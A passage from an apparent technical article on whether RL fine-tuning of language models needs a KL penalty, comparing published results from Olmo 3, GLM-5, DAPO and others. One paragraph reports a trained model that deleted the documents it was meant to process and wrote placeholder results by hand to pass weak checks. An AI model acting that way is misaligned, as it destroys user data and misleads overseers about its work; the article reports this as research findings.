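| Mathematics | 2.71 | 3.57 | 5.87 | 5.85 |
| Writing | 6.72 | 7.13 | 7.45 | 7.92 |
| Open questions | 6.55 | 6.84 | 7.13 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 6.34 | 6.16 | 7.38 | 7.96 |
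| Logic | 4.02 | 3.90 | 5.42 | 6.02 |
| Overall | 4.58 | 4.90 | 6.37 | 6.75 |

The larger model's score fell slightly on professional knowledge, stayed level on mathematics and rose in the other categories. Part of the gain may come from length, because its replies grew from 306 to 380 tokens and GPT-4 tends to rate longer ones higher. But the smaller model's overall score also rose, even though its replies got shorter.

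The team could not have spotted the lost name or the broken JSON from this table. Human evaluation gave slightly more indication of these problems. Judges compared the two 32-billion-parameter models on 400 instructions and preferred the PPO model 30% of the time and the SFT model 15%, with the rest tied. The SFT model's win rate was highest on multilingual tasks (24%) and on extracting information from text (20%), the kind of work for which applications want JSON.

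### Why developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* gives a short argument for removing the KL penalty. RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model learning to reason at length has to move far, so *DAPO* considers the restriction unnecessary. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to slow learning, but it doesn't address whether the model loses other skills without it.

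DAPO's published results don't show how dropping the KL term affects a model's existing skills. The method raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 30 with plain GRPO to 50 in five steps, including a looser upper limit on each update and the removal of prompts that the model always or never solves. Dropping the KL term isn't one of the five steps, and the team tested only mathematics.

Other teams added practical reasons for removing the KL penalty. The *GLM-5* developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". The *Olmo 3* developers called removal common practice, said that it allows less restricted updates, and found that it did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, removed the penalty because the policy and a frozen reference did not both fit in the memory of their two H100 GPUs.

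*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, the method behind later Qwen3 models. GSPO limits the change in the probability of a whole reply instead of each token. *Thinkquel* (2025) notes that the KL term in GSPO is optional. Lambert writes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy.

Lambert's example of a healthy run without a penalty is the OLMo-2-7B run mentioned earlier, which applied GRPO directly to the base model, with no supervised stage, for about a million episodes. The logged KL therefore measures drift from a model that had never learned to act as an assistant, and training was meant to move the model a good deal away from it. The KL rose, then levelled off and fluctuated, which is reassuring, but only for the training prompts.

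### The case for and against

The best argument for dropping the penalty is that it is less needed for its original purpose, preventing over-optimisation, when rewards come from automatic checks. Lambert argues that these rewards are much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models. The experiments that measured forgetting without a penalty also found little of it in many runs with such rewards, at least on tasks similar to the training tasks.

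A small comparison in *AGPO* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their GRPO variant, using three different coefficients.

| β | MATH, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 11.2 | 96.6 | 57.1 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 10.3 | 96.0 | 57.1 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 10.0 | 96.3 | 56.6 |

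If the KL penalty preserved rare ways of solving problems, its benefit should appear with 256 attempts, but it doesn't. However, the differences and the coefficients are both tiny. The researchers preferred β = 0 in practice, even though performance declined noticeably when they trained with it for hundreds of steps.

Automatic checks can be poor too. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review their first 14,601 terminal tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8 to 65.6. Even after the repair, they found two cases in which the trained model knowingly took shortcuts. In one, it deleted the documents it was meant to process, then made placeholder files and wrote the results by hand.

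Not all the rewards in these recipes are automatic checks. In Olmo 3's training, a language model scored the open-ended chat replies. GLM-5's last reinforcement learning stage, for general conversation, combines rules with two kinds of learned reward model, and its developers say one kind is prone to exploitation. The original reason for the penalty still applies in such stages.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, reports that without a KL penalty, the model's entropy dropped sharply and offline tests of single steps became a worse guide to whether the agent could finish real tasks. The correlation between offline test results and real task performance was 0.63 across checkpoints trained without the penalty, and significantly stronger with it. The reported significance level implies only about 14 checkpoints in the group without the penalty, so the difference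 is suggestive at best. If it holds up, developers who drop the penalty lose some ability to detect damage to the model as well as some protection against it.

In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without its KL term when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term measured the distance from the copy of the policy that had just generated the data, and the models were trained from scratch. The result therefore supports keeping updates small, but it doesn't show whether a KL penalty to a reference policy preserves existing skills.

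Agent training has moved the same way. Lambert reports that TMax training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became less stable above ten. He attributes this to drift between the policy being trained and the slightly different copy that generates the replies. The TMax recipe therefore skips any token where the approximate total variation distance between the two copies exceeds 0.1. Like other limits on single steps, this doesn't cap how far the policy drifts over the whole of training.

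### What Olmo 3's scores show

*Olmo 3* has the most useful published scores for a model trained without the penalty, because the developers tested it after each stage. The table shows some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column is for Olmo 3.1, which was trained by continuing the same run.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
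|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, 12 of the 17 scores rose. Only PopQA and AlpacaEval fell by more than a point. In the developers' repeated tests, the typical standard deviation of a PopQA score was about 0.16 points, so measurement noise can't explain PopQA's 6.1-point fall. The fall could still be particular to this training run, but the 7-billion-parameter model's PopQA score also fell, from 24.7 to 23.7.

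Of the skills measured here, the factual recall tested by PopQA is the closest to one that the run didn't train. The reinforcement learning data consisted of about 29% mathematics, 29% precise instructions, 22% coding and 20% general chat. Skills in that mixture mostly improved and recall of facts declined, as one would expect if the training data is the main factor in which skills survive. Chat was an exception. Its score fell by 9.5 points even though the run trained on it, probably because the judge model in training rewarded something different from what AlpacaEval measures. The developers found that removing the penalty caused no over-optimisation, which is a little hard to reconcile with that fall.

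A reference penalty might or might not have preserved the PopQA score. The lost gain had come from DPO, the stage just before, so a penalty towards the DPO model would at least have pulled the policy towards a model with the higher score.

The TMax results are harder to interpret as retention. With terminal tools available, Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 72.2 to 93.3 on AIME and from 46.2 to 55.3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the trained model had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems, which is transfer of a new skill. Neither test would reveal a loss in other skills, such as translation.

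### Repairing the damage afterwards

The *GLM-5* developers dropped the KL term from reasoning training and then added something close to it at the end. They found that training for one goal after another can steadily erode earlier capabilities, so their pipeline finishes with what they call on-policy cross-stage distillation. The final checkpoints of the earlier stages serve as teachers. The model answers prompts from each teacher's own training set, and each token gets the advantage

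log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

This is −ℓ_t from the earlier formulas, with the teacher in place of the reference. If we ignore each token's effect on later tokens and the limits on each update, the stage follows the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy to the teacher.

GLM-5's developers moved the KL from the new task's prompts to the old tasks' prompts, where in theory it protects old skills. They also moved it from the middle of training to the end, where it can't slow learning. Using several teachers instead of a single reference lets each teacher cover what it does best.

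The method's prompts come from the earlier stages' training sets, so a skill that only pretraining taught gets no direct protection. Like any method that uses reverse KL, it also rarely restores a way of answering that the model has stopped using. The developers evidently added this stage because they found that balanced training data within each stage was not enough.

### What such reports can and cannot establish

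Olmo 3 shows that a capable model can keep or improve most of its measured skills through 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A model can still lose a specific behaviour with the penalty in place, as ChatGLM did.

Released models are poor evidence of what the penalty contributes, because none of these developers released the same model trained with and without it. A 32-billion-parameter PPO run took Hou and colleagues two to three days on at least 64 GPUs. *Olmo 3* reports that the length and expense of reinforcement learning runs kept its developers from testing every choice of data and algorithm separately. They tested algorithm changes mainly on mathematics, where a loss of factual recall would not show.

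Every recipe also combines several safeguards. Olmo 3 used DPO with its implicit penalty, a mixture of four kinds of data, limits on each update and a supervised checkpoint made by averaging the weights of two runs. ChatGLM used the KL penalty, the extra supervised loss and the baseline reply. If a skill survives in such a model, any of these could be responsible. Mixed data makes it hard even to ask which safeguard preserved a skill, because a stable mathematics score in a model that is training on mathematics reflects learning as much as retention.

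Choosing among checkpoints also hides some losses. Ivison and colleagues reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite, partly because some runs collapsed later. The Olmo developers selected their supervised and DPO checkpoints using the same benchmarks they reported, so only losses on those benchmarks had a chance of being caught before release.

The missing comparison would be feasible for a smaller model. The *Olmo 3* developers trained their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model twice, once in about 15 days and again in six after improving their software, and got similar performance. A third run with a small KL penalty, scored on the same 17 benchmarks, would show whether the penalty reduces the model's drop in score on PopQA.
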